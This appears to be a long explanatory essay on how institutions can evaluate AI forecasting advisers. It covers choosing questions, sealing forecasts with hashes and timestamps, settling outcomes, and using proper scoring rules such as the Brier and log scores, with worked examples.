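Suppose an AI system tells a foreign ministry that a government abroad is fragile, that a cut in bread subsidies would cause unrest, and that the ministry should send home non-essential embassy staff. Nobody can settle whether a government is "fragile". The question writer instead looks for facts that would change the recommendation, and gives each one a threshold, a date and a source:

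- Will the government announce a cut in the bread subsidy by 31 March?
- Will at least two of three named news agencies report a protest of 10,000 or more people in the capital by 30 June?
- Will the capital's airport close to commercial flights for 48 hours or more by 30 June?

The advice never mentioned airports, but the airport question may matter most because staff who can still fly out in June need not leave in March. Someone independent of the vendor should write all the questions before the system gives any probabilities. Otherwise, whoever chooses the questions may be tempted to keep those on which the system's answers are confident. Questions about what would happen if the ministry took a particular course are harder to score, because the ministry can take only one course.

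The ministry also has to choose which advice to score. The fairest method is to log every request for advice and sample the log at random, with extra draws for important categories. Suppose the log holds 900 routine requests and 100 high-stakes ones. A reviewer samples 90 of the routine requests and 50 of the high-stakes ones, and writes one question for each. If the system scores 0.10 on the routine questions and 0.25 on the high-stakes ones, the plain average is 0.154. Weighting each question by the number of requests it represents (ten for a routine one, two for a high-stakes one) gives 0.115, which reflects the ministry's workload. For a high-stakes decision such as whether to evacuate an embassy, the relevant score is 0.25.

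### Why convenient questions mislead

Public benchmarks tend to take questions from wherever they are plentiful. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, the live benchmark behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Of these, 3,353 (52%) concerned security and defence, and all but 133 of those came from one database of armed conflict. The questions from that database follow a few templates, many of them about whether conflict will increase in a given region. Only 297 questions (under 5%) concerned healthcare and biology.

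The benchmark takes about half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which makes conflict data less dominant but adds other biases. More than half of the Polymarket questions in the breakdown were about sports. Manifold, where users write their own, has many personal questions, such as whether the writer will go to the gym that day. A hospital could learn little from an average score across this mixture.

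The choice of questions can affect a score more than the choice of forecaster. In Tiwari and colleagues' data, the same method scored 0.055 on questions from forecasting crowds and 0.241 on questions about financial markets, where lower is better. A vendor could make its record look much better by leaving out the financial questions.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, collects its topics from decision-makers and warns that forecasting otherwise risks becoming a "parlor game". It complains that ForecastBench's questions about real-world events include whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company competes with AI forecasters, but it is right to want topics from decision-makers. Their nominations can still be biased, because people nominate what already worries them, and an official who championed the system may nominate subjects it handles well.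 Drawing some questions at random from the advice log reduces both biases.

### Distant and rare events

A record opened in January will have results by June only for questions that settled within five months, even if the ministry also asked many questions about the next three years. Early results on long questions are also misleading because, as in the older datasets, most questions that settle early have the answer yes. The ministry can avoid this bias by leaving long questions out of the score until their deadlines pass.

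An evaluator can learn something sooner by asking for forecasts of milestones that the advice implies, such as a new tax's revenue in the first year. Accurate forecasts for the first year are only weak evidence that forecasts for the third will be accurate, so it makes sense to report scores for different horizons separately.

An average score can hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who gives the true base rate *b* has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for the 50% questions and 0.0475 for the 5% questions. Someone who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others will average 0.125. Someone who knows only the base rate for the rare events but gets the 50% questions down to 0.15 will average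 about 0.099, which is the better score because lower is better. An embassy worried about a coup would probably still prefer the forecaster who can predict rare events.

Scoring rare events separately solves that problem but leaves few cases to judge by, since only about two of 200 events with a 1% chance will happen. The ministry can ask the same question about many countries, or ask about a more common precursor, such as large protests. It can also sample more heavily from countries that look risky, provided it chooses them using only information available at the time.

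### Questions written by machine

Language models can now do much of the work of writing questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that can start from any text. One AI agent searches the web and proposes rough questions, and another adds exact rules for settling them. Further agents check each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a web search could settle it. From 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, the system wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. They all asked about events in the last months of 2025 that had not yet happened, so they lack the clues to the outcome that questions written afterwards can contain.

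An expert settled 100 of the questions by hand and found that three had to be annulled, two of them because the named source did not publish the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all the questions would need annulling, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%, compared with a historical rate of about 8% for human-written questions on Metaculus. Outside forecasters were harsher, rejecting 8.1% of a set of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting. The system settled about 4.9% of questions wrongly. Settling questions by hand took 13 minutes each, so the full set would take about 325 hours.

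The topics followed the news, and 121 of the questions concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, so a single breakthrough or breakdown could have decided many of them. A ministry could generate questions from its own advice log instead, though the error rates for news may not hold for ward notes or intelligence reports. The agents also search the live web, so their search terms could reveal the contents of a confidential memo. The model under test should not write the questions, in case it favours subjects it does well on.

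### Advice that is more than prediction

People often want something other than a forecast from an adviser, such as an option nobody had considered, an explanation of why a programme is failing, or an argument that a risk is not worth taking. None of these is a probability that someone can later compare with an outcome. Better forecasts also do not guarantee better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study in which AI support made demand forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

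A prediction record can score the factual premises of such advice, but not the value judgments it also depends on. Consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for suspected sepsis. If treating a patient who has sepsis brings a benefit *B*, and treating one who does not have it does harm *H*, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and a forecast of 12% favours treatment. If the benefit is only four times the harm, the threshold is 20%, and the same forecast favours waiting. How much worse a missed infection is than an unnecessary treatment depends partly on what the patient values, so a record of forecasts cannot settle it.

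The reply works partly for options. A proposal to pay parents to vaccinate their children depends on a forecast of how many more would do so, and a ministry that tries it can check that forecast. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested language models on such predictions and found that more capable models seemed to do better, though fewer results were available from after those models' knowledge cutoffs. But an adviser scored only on forecasts gets no credit for having thought of the option. An unimaginative adviser may even score better, because the effects of familiar policies are easier to predict.

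Explanations can be tested when they lead to different predictions. If attendance at a clinic fell because of a new fee, it should recover when the clinic drops the fee, but if it fell because a bus route was cancelled, it probably won't. When two explanations predict the same events, a prediction record can't show which is right.

The reply fails for value judgments, although the before-and-after design can still measure how much an adviser influences people. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Before deciding, they talked to a language model, another person or nobody, with about 150 decision-makers in each condition. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. A change would have shown that the advice was persuasive, but not how much people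 ought to give.

An institution can estimate how much of its adviser's work a forecasting record would cover. Suppose a reviewer samples 100 pieces of advice and tries to write a forecasting question that bears on each decision. If the reviewer can do this for 70 of them, a forecasting record covers most of what the adviser does. If the reviewer can do it for only 15, because staff mostly ask for ideas or ethical judgments, the institution needs a different main standard for that work.

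## Recording forecasts so they cannot be changed, and settling outcomes

Once an institution has chosen its questions, it has to record each forecast so that nobody can alter it later, and then decide what happened. Both stages give people opportunities to make an AI system look more accurate than it is.

### What to save

Each entry should hold enough for a stranger to rerun the forecast and settle the question without consulting the people who wrote it.

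| Part | What to save |
|---|---|
| Question | The full text, with definitions and the deadline |
| Settlement rule | What counts as yes or no, which source decides, and what happens if that source stops publishing |
| Probability | The number and the model's full answer; if the system runs several times, every run and the rule for combining them |
| Time | When the system stopped gathering information, and when it gave the probability |
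| Model version | The exact version label and settings |
| Prompt | The request, plus any standing instructions from the developer |
| Tools | What the system could use, such as web search, and a log of what it did |
| Information | Copies of the documents it read |

A forecast can be made later than its stated date. Bosse and colleagues had finished their web research in October 2025 when a new model, Gemini 3 Pro, came out. They gave it the October research and a false date, and had it forecast the same questions, some of which may already have settled. The model could not search the web at that stage, so it probably didn't know the answers, but a strict ledger would have to list any forecast made after its question settled as a replay.

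Standing instructions are easy to overlook. Paleka and colleagues note that most developers leave a model's weights alone after releasing a version, but may still edit its instructions. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, which took place after the model's knowledge cutoff. An institution that uses a model through a chat website may not be able to see such instructions, and so can't save them. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), a test of football predictions, recommends collecting several independent forecasts from each model, partly because a hidden update can affect a single answer.

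### Sealing a forecast

A ministry that doesn't mind who reads its forecasts can post them on a site it doesn't control. If it wants to keep them private for now, it can use a cryptographic commitment. This relies on a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, even a slight change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

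1. The forecaster writes a file containing the question, the probability (say 15%) and a long random secret.
2. The forecaster publishes the file's hash before the deadline and keeps the file private.
3. Later, the forecaster publishes the file, including the secret.
4. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. If the forecaster has changed 15% to 5%, the two won't match.

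Without the secret, a rival could work out the forecast. There are only 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so someone who knew the question and the file's layout could quickly hash all 101 versions and see which one matched. A 32-byte secret, the length Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Each file needs a new secret, because revealing one would expose any other forecasts that share it. Cryptographers call the two guarantees hiding and binding. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines hiding to mean that the commitment leaks nothing about its contents, and binding to mean that its maker cannot feasibly open it to show something else.

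A commitment does not prove when the forecaster made it. A vendor that posts hashes on its own website could quietly replace them after the event. The forecaster can get independent evidence of the date from a timestamping authority, using the procedure in *RFC 3161*, an internet standard (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001). The forecaster sends the authority the hash, and the authority adds the time, signs both and sends them back. The authority never sees the forecast, but readers have to trust it and its clock.

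OpenTimestamps, a free service, uses Bitcoin's public ledger to avoid relying on one authority. It combines many hashes into one and records it in a timestamped Bitcoin block. Its developer, Peter Todd, estimates that block times are very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. That is precise enough for a forecast about a ceasefire three months away, but not for a sepsis warning that covers the next 24 hours. Forecasters can also use both methods, as *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) did for every file it sealed.

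Even careful researchers skip independent timestamping. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) is unusually open about its failures, reporting that only 32 of the 83 separate claims in its 37 predictions met the stated threshold. But the team kept the predictions in a private repository and acknowledges that no third party timestamped them, so readers have to trust the dates. *Inside the Trap* (2026) notes that its hashes show only that its files are unchanged, so it also lists when each plan reached GitHub, a public code-sharing site. One plan arrived less than four minutes before the researchers submitted the experiment it described.

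### Forecasts that nobody sees

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, but not that the forecaster had no other files. Todd points out that someone who foresaw an argument over an online chat could have timestamped two conflicting versions of it. Forecasts are especially vulnerable to this because the possible answers are known in advance. A vendor can seal one file that gives a ceasefire 95% and another that gives it 5%, wait for the outcome, then reveal the better one and delete the other. By doing this for every question, the vendor can get a Brier score of 0.0025 on each without any skill, and all its hashes and timestamps will be genuine.

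The remedy is to register the full list of questions with an outside body before the first forecast, and to allow one sealed forecast per question from one named system. The vendor then cannot also submit the opposite forecast, and any question it skips is visible. The institution also needs to penalize forecasts that a vendor seals but never opens, for example by giving them the worst possible score. Otherwise the vendor could open only the forecasts that turned out to be right.

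A hospital doesn't know in advance who will fall ill, so it can register a rule instead of a list of questions, such as one forecast at 08:00 each day for every adult on the ward. It can then check the number of forecasts in the ledger against its admission records. If the records show there should be 1,240 forecasts and the ledger has 1,190, then 50 are missing.

*Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a log in which each record includes the hash of the one before it, and even crashed runs get a record. Removing or reordering records breaks this chain, which makes later deletions visible. A dishonest vendor could still keep two complete chains, so vendors should have to give the latest hash to an outside party regularly.

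Public competitions have a similar weakness. On Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's platform, anyone can open an account, so a developer could enter 20 agents and advertise the best. Their claim that an agent cannot report its record selectively is true only of a single account. Paleka and colleagues describe a gamble that would make entering several agents more effective. In 2023, a forecaster could have guessed who would win the next US presidential election and based every forecast about American politics in 2025 on that guess, with about an even chance of an excellent score. A developer with two agents could have used one to bet on each candidate. Competitions therefore need to know who is behind each account and report all of a developer's entries together.

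### Gaps, updates and new versions

Systems crash, time out and refuse to answer, so some questions will have no forecast. Leaving those questions out can make a system look better than it is if it fails most often on the hard ones, though it does no harm if the failures are unrelated to the questions. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions with an average score of 0.10. Filling in 50% for the other 20 (a score of 0.25 each) raises the average to 0.13. The institution could fill in a base rate instead of 50%, but it should choose the method in advance and publish how many forecasts were missing.

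Forecasts change as news arrives. Each update should be a new entry, with the old one left in place, and the institution should decide beforehand which entry counts. Suppose a system forecasts the chance of a ceasefire by the end of 30 November. It gives 15% from 1 September, 30% from 1 October and 2% from 29 November, and there is no ceasefire. Its last forecast has a Brier score of 0.0004, mostly because the deadline was close. The average over all 91 days is 0.066. If the ministry made its decision on 10 October, the relevant forecast was the 30%, which scores 0.09.

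When the vendor replaces the model, the new version needs its own record. If the old version made 400 forecasts and the new one has made 50, a pooled average mostly reflects the old version's performance. If the old version is still available, running both on the same questions for a while shows how far they differ. The old record should stay public, because otherwise the vendor could hide poor results by announcing a new version.

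Customers who reach a model over the internet may not notice that it has changed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a possible safeguard, in which the provider publishes a commitment to its model during an audit. The provider can then prove mathematically that later answers came from that model, without revealing the model.

### Deciding what happened

The people who settle the questions should not work for the vendor or see the forecasts. A judge who knows that the system gave a probability of 95% may lean towards yes in a borderline case. If the answer requires interpretation, two judges can decide independently, using a saved copy of the source, and a third can break ties.

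Some questions have no answer under their own rules. Of the 100 questions an expert checked for Bosse and colleagues, one had to be voided because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. Judges should void a question only for reasons the institution listed beforehand, and only before they learn the forecasts. Otherwise the vendor will be tempted to claim that any question its system got wrong was ambiguous. Voided questions should stay in the ledger, along with the reasons for voiding them.

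Language models can do much of this work, but not yet reliably enough to go unchecked. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, with another model, Opus 4.5, to settle disagreements. In the expert's sample of 100 questions, this method gave two wrong answers and settled two questions that it should have voided. The team estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8% because the sample contained only four errors. The Gemini copies would have voided none of the full set of 1,499 questions, and Opus voided only five, although the expert's sample suggests that nearly 60 should have been voided. Gemini tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

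Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the forecasters being tested, so it could have misread a question the same way in both roles. An institution can measure such errors by having a person settle 100 random questions, which would take about 22 hours at the expert's pace.

Polymarket relies on outsiders to settle outcomes. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and Polymarket accepts the proposal if nobody challenges it within about two hours. A disputed outcome takes four to six days and can go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes up to the end of November 2025, a dispute rate of about 1%. The share of proposals that were wrong could differ from this, since some errors may go undisputed and some disputed proposals may be right. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026),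 in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early.

The vote can also go wrong. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trades covered whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that there was no qualifying agreement, but someone proposed "yes" as the outcome, others challenged it, and the system accepted it. Voters may hold bets on the outcome they are deciding, and Polymarket's design has no independent check on the result. Liu and colleagues propose a second stage of review that can penalise voters for a wrong decision. The organisers of a benchmark that copies Polymarket's outcomes, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's does, can't tamper with those outcomes or correct them, so the benchmark would have marked down every forecaster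 who correctly expected no deal.

Rules can also change while a question is open. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications among about 185,000 questions. Polymarket's policy bars clarifications from changing a question's fundamental intent, but even a small change may matter to someone who has already given a probability. A ledger should keep every version of the rules and show which one applied at the time of each forecast. If a clarification would reverse the answer, it is safest to void the earlier forecasts.

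A hospital or ministry can copy the idea of a second review by letting people appeal to a new panel that hasn't seen the forecasts. But if only the vendor appeals, the panel will correct the mistakes that hurt the vendor's system and miss those that helped it. The random manual check should therefore cover questions that nobody has disputed.

### What a reader can check in a public record

The State of AI Report, an annual survey by the investment firm Air Street Capital, shows that readers can check a lot about forecasts without cryptography. Each edition ends with up to ten predictions for the next year, which the following edition grades. By 2026 the authors had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Their success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% counting each partial hit as half.

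Old editions of the State of AI Report are public, so readers can check that no predictions have disappeared. *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, Chalmers and colleagues, 2023) contains ten predictions, and the report's online scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, has grades for all ten.

The wording of the predictions is less secure. The authors state that they never edit a prediction after publication. In 2023 they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of inference chips, which run trained models. The scorecard gives the wording as "acquires or builds" and counts the prediction as correct, with a note that the 2024 edition broadened the wording. The scorecard's explanation mentions companies building their own chips, but no acquisition.

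Other grades look generous too. In 2021 the authors predicted that small models would match a record accuracy of 90.88% in image recognition at a tenth of the record-holder's size. They counted this as a hit, citing a model that reached 89.53% at about a fifth of the size. They gave a partial hit to a prediction that regulators would investigate an AI media company over the 2024 US election, explaining "Not yet, but there's still time." Grading the chip and media company predictions as misses and the image recognition one as a partial hit would lower the two success rates to 45% and 54%. The 2026 edition also gave a partial hit to a prediction about that November's elections before they had taken place. In a ledger, that prediction would have stayed open.

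A reader can't tell whether 48% is good. The predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. That is plausible for many of the predictions, but the correct ones also include that NVIDIA's competitors would not weaken its position and that global AI governance would make limited progress.

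## Scoring probability forecasts

Once the outcomes are known, the institution needs a formula that turns the probabilities and outcomes into a score. A bad formula rewards forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted weather forecasters into "hedging", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather.

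Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* cannot expect a better score by reporting a different probability. The rule is strictly proper if reporting any other probability gives a worse expected score.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*. If the event happens, the Brier score is (1 − *q*)², and if it doesn't, the score is *q*². The forecaster therefore expects

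*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster has no control over *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* = *p*. Honesty is therefore the only best policy, and the Brier score is strictly proper. Someone who believes 30% can expect 0.21 by reporting it, or 0.25 by reporting 10%. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice the modern ones.)

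Many other scores have this property. Plotted against *p*, an honest forecaster's expected score, *p*(1 − *p*), forms an arch that is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. If a forecaster believes *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is the height at *p* of the line tangent to the arch at *q*. The arch lies below its tangent lines, so this score is higher, and therefore worse, unless *q* = *p*. Any smooth arch with no straight stretches gives a strictly proper score in the same way. Leonard Savage described this construction in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

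Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster put more than 50% on the right answer, does not meet this standard. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper. This means an honest report does as well as any other, but a forecaster who believes 51% can report 99% and get the same score. Accuracy is also nearly useless for rare events. If coups happen in 1% of the countries on a list, a system that gives every country a 0% chance is right 99% of the time. The FiveThirtyNine team used accuracy to compare its system with the Metaculus crowd.

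The average absolute gap between probability and outcome is worse still, and *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists it as improper. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected gap is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), so a forecaster who believes anything below 50% does best by reporting zero. Someone who believes 30% can expect a gap of 0.42 by reporting 30% and 0.30 by reporting zero.

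### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, or log score. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. It is also strictly proper, but it penalises confident mistakes far more heavily.

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
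| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast of 100% only slightly more than a wrong forecast of 99%. The log score gives a wrong forecast of 100% an infinite penalty, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however good the rest of the record is.

The difference between the Brier and log scores matters most for rare events. Suppose the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, and one forecaster reports 0% while another reports 0.2%. Both are off by the same amount, so the Brier score gives them the same expected extra penalty, one in a million, compared with reporting the true chance. Under the log score, the expected extra penalty is about 0.0003 for the forecaster who reported 0.2% and infinite for the one who reported 0%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring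 rules* (2021) suggests reserving the Brier score for cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. By that standard, the Brier score is unsuitable for judging coup warnings that an embassy relies on.

Even strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, where one person reports 90% and another 51%. The Brier score favours 51%, which is slightly closer, while the spherical score, also strictly proper, favours 90%. An institution that chooses the score after seeing the forecasts may therefore be choosing which forecaster wins.

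### Forecasts of numbers

A finance ministry usually wants to know how high inflation will be, not only whether it will exceed 3%. A forecast of a number can assign probabilities across the possible values, and the continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to such forecasts. For every possible threshold, the evaluator takes the forecast probability that the result is at or below the threshold, subtracts 1 if the result was at or below it and 0 otherwise, and squares the difference. The score is the integral of these squared differences over all thresholds, and it has the same units as the quantity being forecast.

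Suppose inflation turns out to be 2.6%. A system that spread its probability evenly between 2% and 4% scores 0.25 percentage points. One that spread it evenly between 0% and 6% gets a worse score of 0.53 because its range was wider. One that gave the single figure 3% scores 0.40, since the score for a single figure is just its distance from the outcome. The same score can therefore be used to compare a language model that gives a range with an official forecast that gives one number.

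The log score can also be used for forecasts of numbers, but it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the exact result. As Gneiting and Raftery note, it gives no credit for near misses. If the answer is 2.6%, a ministry would probably prefer a forecast concentrated around 2.7% to one concentrated around 9%, but the two get the same log score if they gave that answer the same small probability.

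### Separating calibration from discrimination

An average Brier score does not show what is wrong with a system. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. To calculate them, group together all the forecasts that gave the same probability. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often it happened in each group and how often it happened overall. Both averages count each group in proportion to its size. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the overall frequency. (Murphy's own names for the first two are reliability and resolution.)

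Suppose a system forecasts ten events. It gives five of them an 80% chance, and four happen. It gives the other five a 20% chance, and one happens. Eight of the squared errors are 0.04 and two are 0.64, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.16. If the system had given 95% and 5% instead, the same outcomes would have produced a score of about 0.18, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better.

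| | Reports of 80% and 20% | Reports of 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Discrimination | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

The bolder system separates likely from unlikely events just as well as before. Its entire loss of 0.0225 comes from overstating its confidence by 15 percentage points (0.15² = 0.0225).

Measuring calibration and discrimination separately helps an institution judge whether it can repair the system. A statistical correction can fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain. If patients given a 95% probability of illness fall ill 80% of the time, a hospital that knows this can relabel the output as 80%. But if they fall ill no more often than patients given 5%, relabelling won't help.

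Brier's own data include an example of a fixable error. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%. The forecasters were good at telling wet days from dry ones but much too ready to predict rain.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* reports that, with small samples, the calculation makes the score a forecaster could reach through recalibration look better than it is. In the extreme case where ten forecasts give ten different probabilities, each probability group contains one forecast, whose event happened either 100% or 0% of the time. Discrimination then looks perfect, even if the forecaster picked the numbers at random. Evaluators therefore usually group similar probabilities together,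 such as everything from 30% to 40%, and should fix the groups in advance.

### Why calibration alone misleads

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still provide no useful information. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each. If a front-runner wins, this forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the cardinals given 10% became pope and none of those given 0.5% did.

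Proper scores correctly rank the informed forecaster higher. The informed forecaster's Brier score is 0.0085 and the other's is 0.0099, where lower is better. Their log scores differ more, at 0.032 and 0.056. The informed forecaster's poor calibration may also be due to chance, since there was only one conclave. If one of the front-runners won about half the time over many conclaves, 10% each would be about right.

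The Brier averages in this example are close because rare events leave little room to improve on the base rate. Compared with forecasting the base rate, perfect foresight lowers the average Brier score by 0.0099 for events with a 1% chance and by 0.25 for events with an even chance. This is why the forecaster who foresaw every rare event came second in Paleka and colleagues' mixed test. The log score narrows the gap, but that forecaster still comes second, with an average of about 0.347 compared with 0.338 for the other.

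### Skill against a baseline

An average of 0.16 could be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. A skill score puts it in context by comparing it with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (system's average score ÷ baseline's average score).

A skill of zero means the forecasts were no better than the baseline, 100% means they were perfect, and a negative number means they were worse than the baseline. Brier printed ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Against that baseline, the skill was 55%. But nobody could have known beforehand that it would rain exactly three times. If older weather records had suggested 20%, that baseline would have scored 0.44, making the skill 57%. The institution should fix the baseline before the outcomes are known and choose one that people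 might actually use instead of the system, such as the ward's current warning chart or a market price.

Skill scores can tempt forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe, which Brier wanted to prevent. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the baseline for a single question is 20% and the forecaster agrees with it. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline's score is only 0.04, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the forecaster's own error. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 1.5% instead of 20%. This incentive fades when the institution divides one long-run average by another, but remains if it calculates a skill score for each question and averages those. Subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem, because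 the forecaster can't affect the amount subtracted.

Neither method makes records on different questions fully comparable, because a baseline may be harder to beat on some questions than on others. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty in its own way, but a hospital comparing two vendors can avoid the problem by testing both on the same patients.

### Scoring by the cost of errors

When the institution knows how it will act on a forecast, it can score the resulting decisions directly. In the earlier sepsis example, failing to treat a patient with sepsis is nine times as harmful as treating one without it, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above 10%. Suppose two systems assess the same 100 patients.

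| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to 20 higher-risk patients, of whom 4 develop sepsis | 8% | 40% |
| Probability given to 80 lower-risk patients, of whom 1 does | 1% | 1% |
| Brier score | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Cases missed | 5 | 1 |
| Patients treated needlessly | 0 | 16 |
| Total cost, counting a needless treatment as 1 | 45 | 25 |

For the higher-risk group, System A forecasts a risk of 8% and System B forecasts 40%. The true rate is 20%, so System A is closer and has the better Brier score. But System A's forecasts never cross the treatment threshold, so the hospital would have done just as well with no system. System B overstates the risk but leads to better decisions. Both systems separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients equally well, and recalibration would give them the same forecasts.

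Such a cost-based score is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls, so with a threshold of 10%, forecasts of 11% and 90% count the same. That may not matter to a doctor who treats at 10%, but it matters to one whose patient dreads the treatment and wants it only above 30%. The threshold also has to be in the ledger beforehand, or the vendor can search for one that makes its system look good.

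An institution often serves many people who act at different probability thresholds, and the ordinary scores are compromises among them. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a theorem by Schervish that, under mild conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted total of the losses from decisions made at each possible threshold. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score weights a threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The log score therefore suits an embassy that would evacuate at a 1% or 2% chance of disaster. A hospital whose doctors treat at thresholds between 5% and 20% could instead average the losses over that range alone.

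### How prizes break honesty

All these proofs assume that the forecaster wants the best expected score. A contestant who wants to beat the others may have reason to report a probability they don't believe. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who put the same event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports anything above 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

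Some contestants submit the forecasts most likely to win a prize instead of the ones they believe. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament between a perfect forecaster and 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of them. Distorting a single forecast helped much less when the tournament had about ten questions or more.

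Longer forecasting contests don't always remove the incentive to misreport probabilities. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster can have a reason to report more moderate probabilities however many events there are. They also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better.

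More questions don't help at all if one hidden fact influences most of the answers. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a long series of coin flips. A secret toss decides beforehand whether every flip will have a two-thirds chance of heads or a one-third chance. Three people forecast the whole series in advance:

| Forecast for every flip | Average log score if heads are favoured | Average log score if tails are favoured | Average of the two |
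|---|---|---|---|
| 67% heads | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50% heads | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33% heads | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

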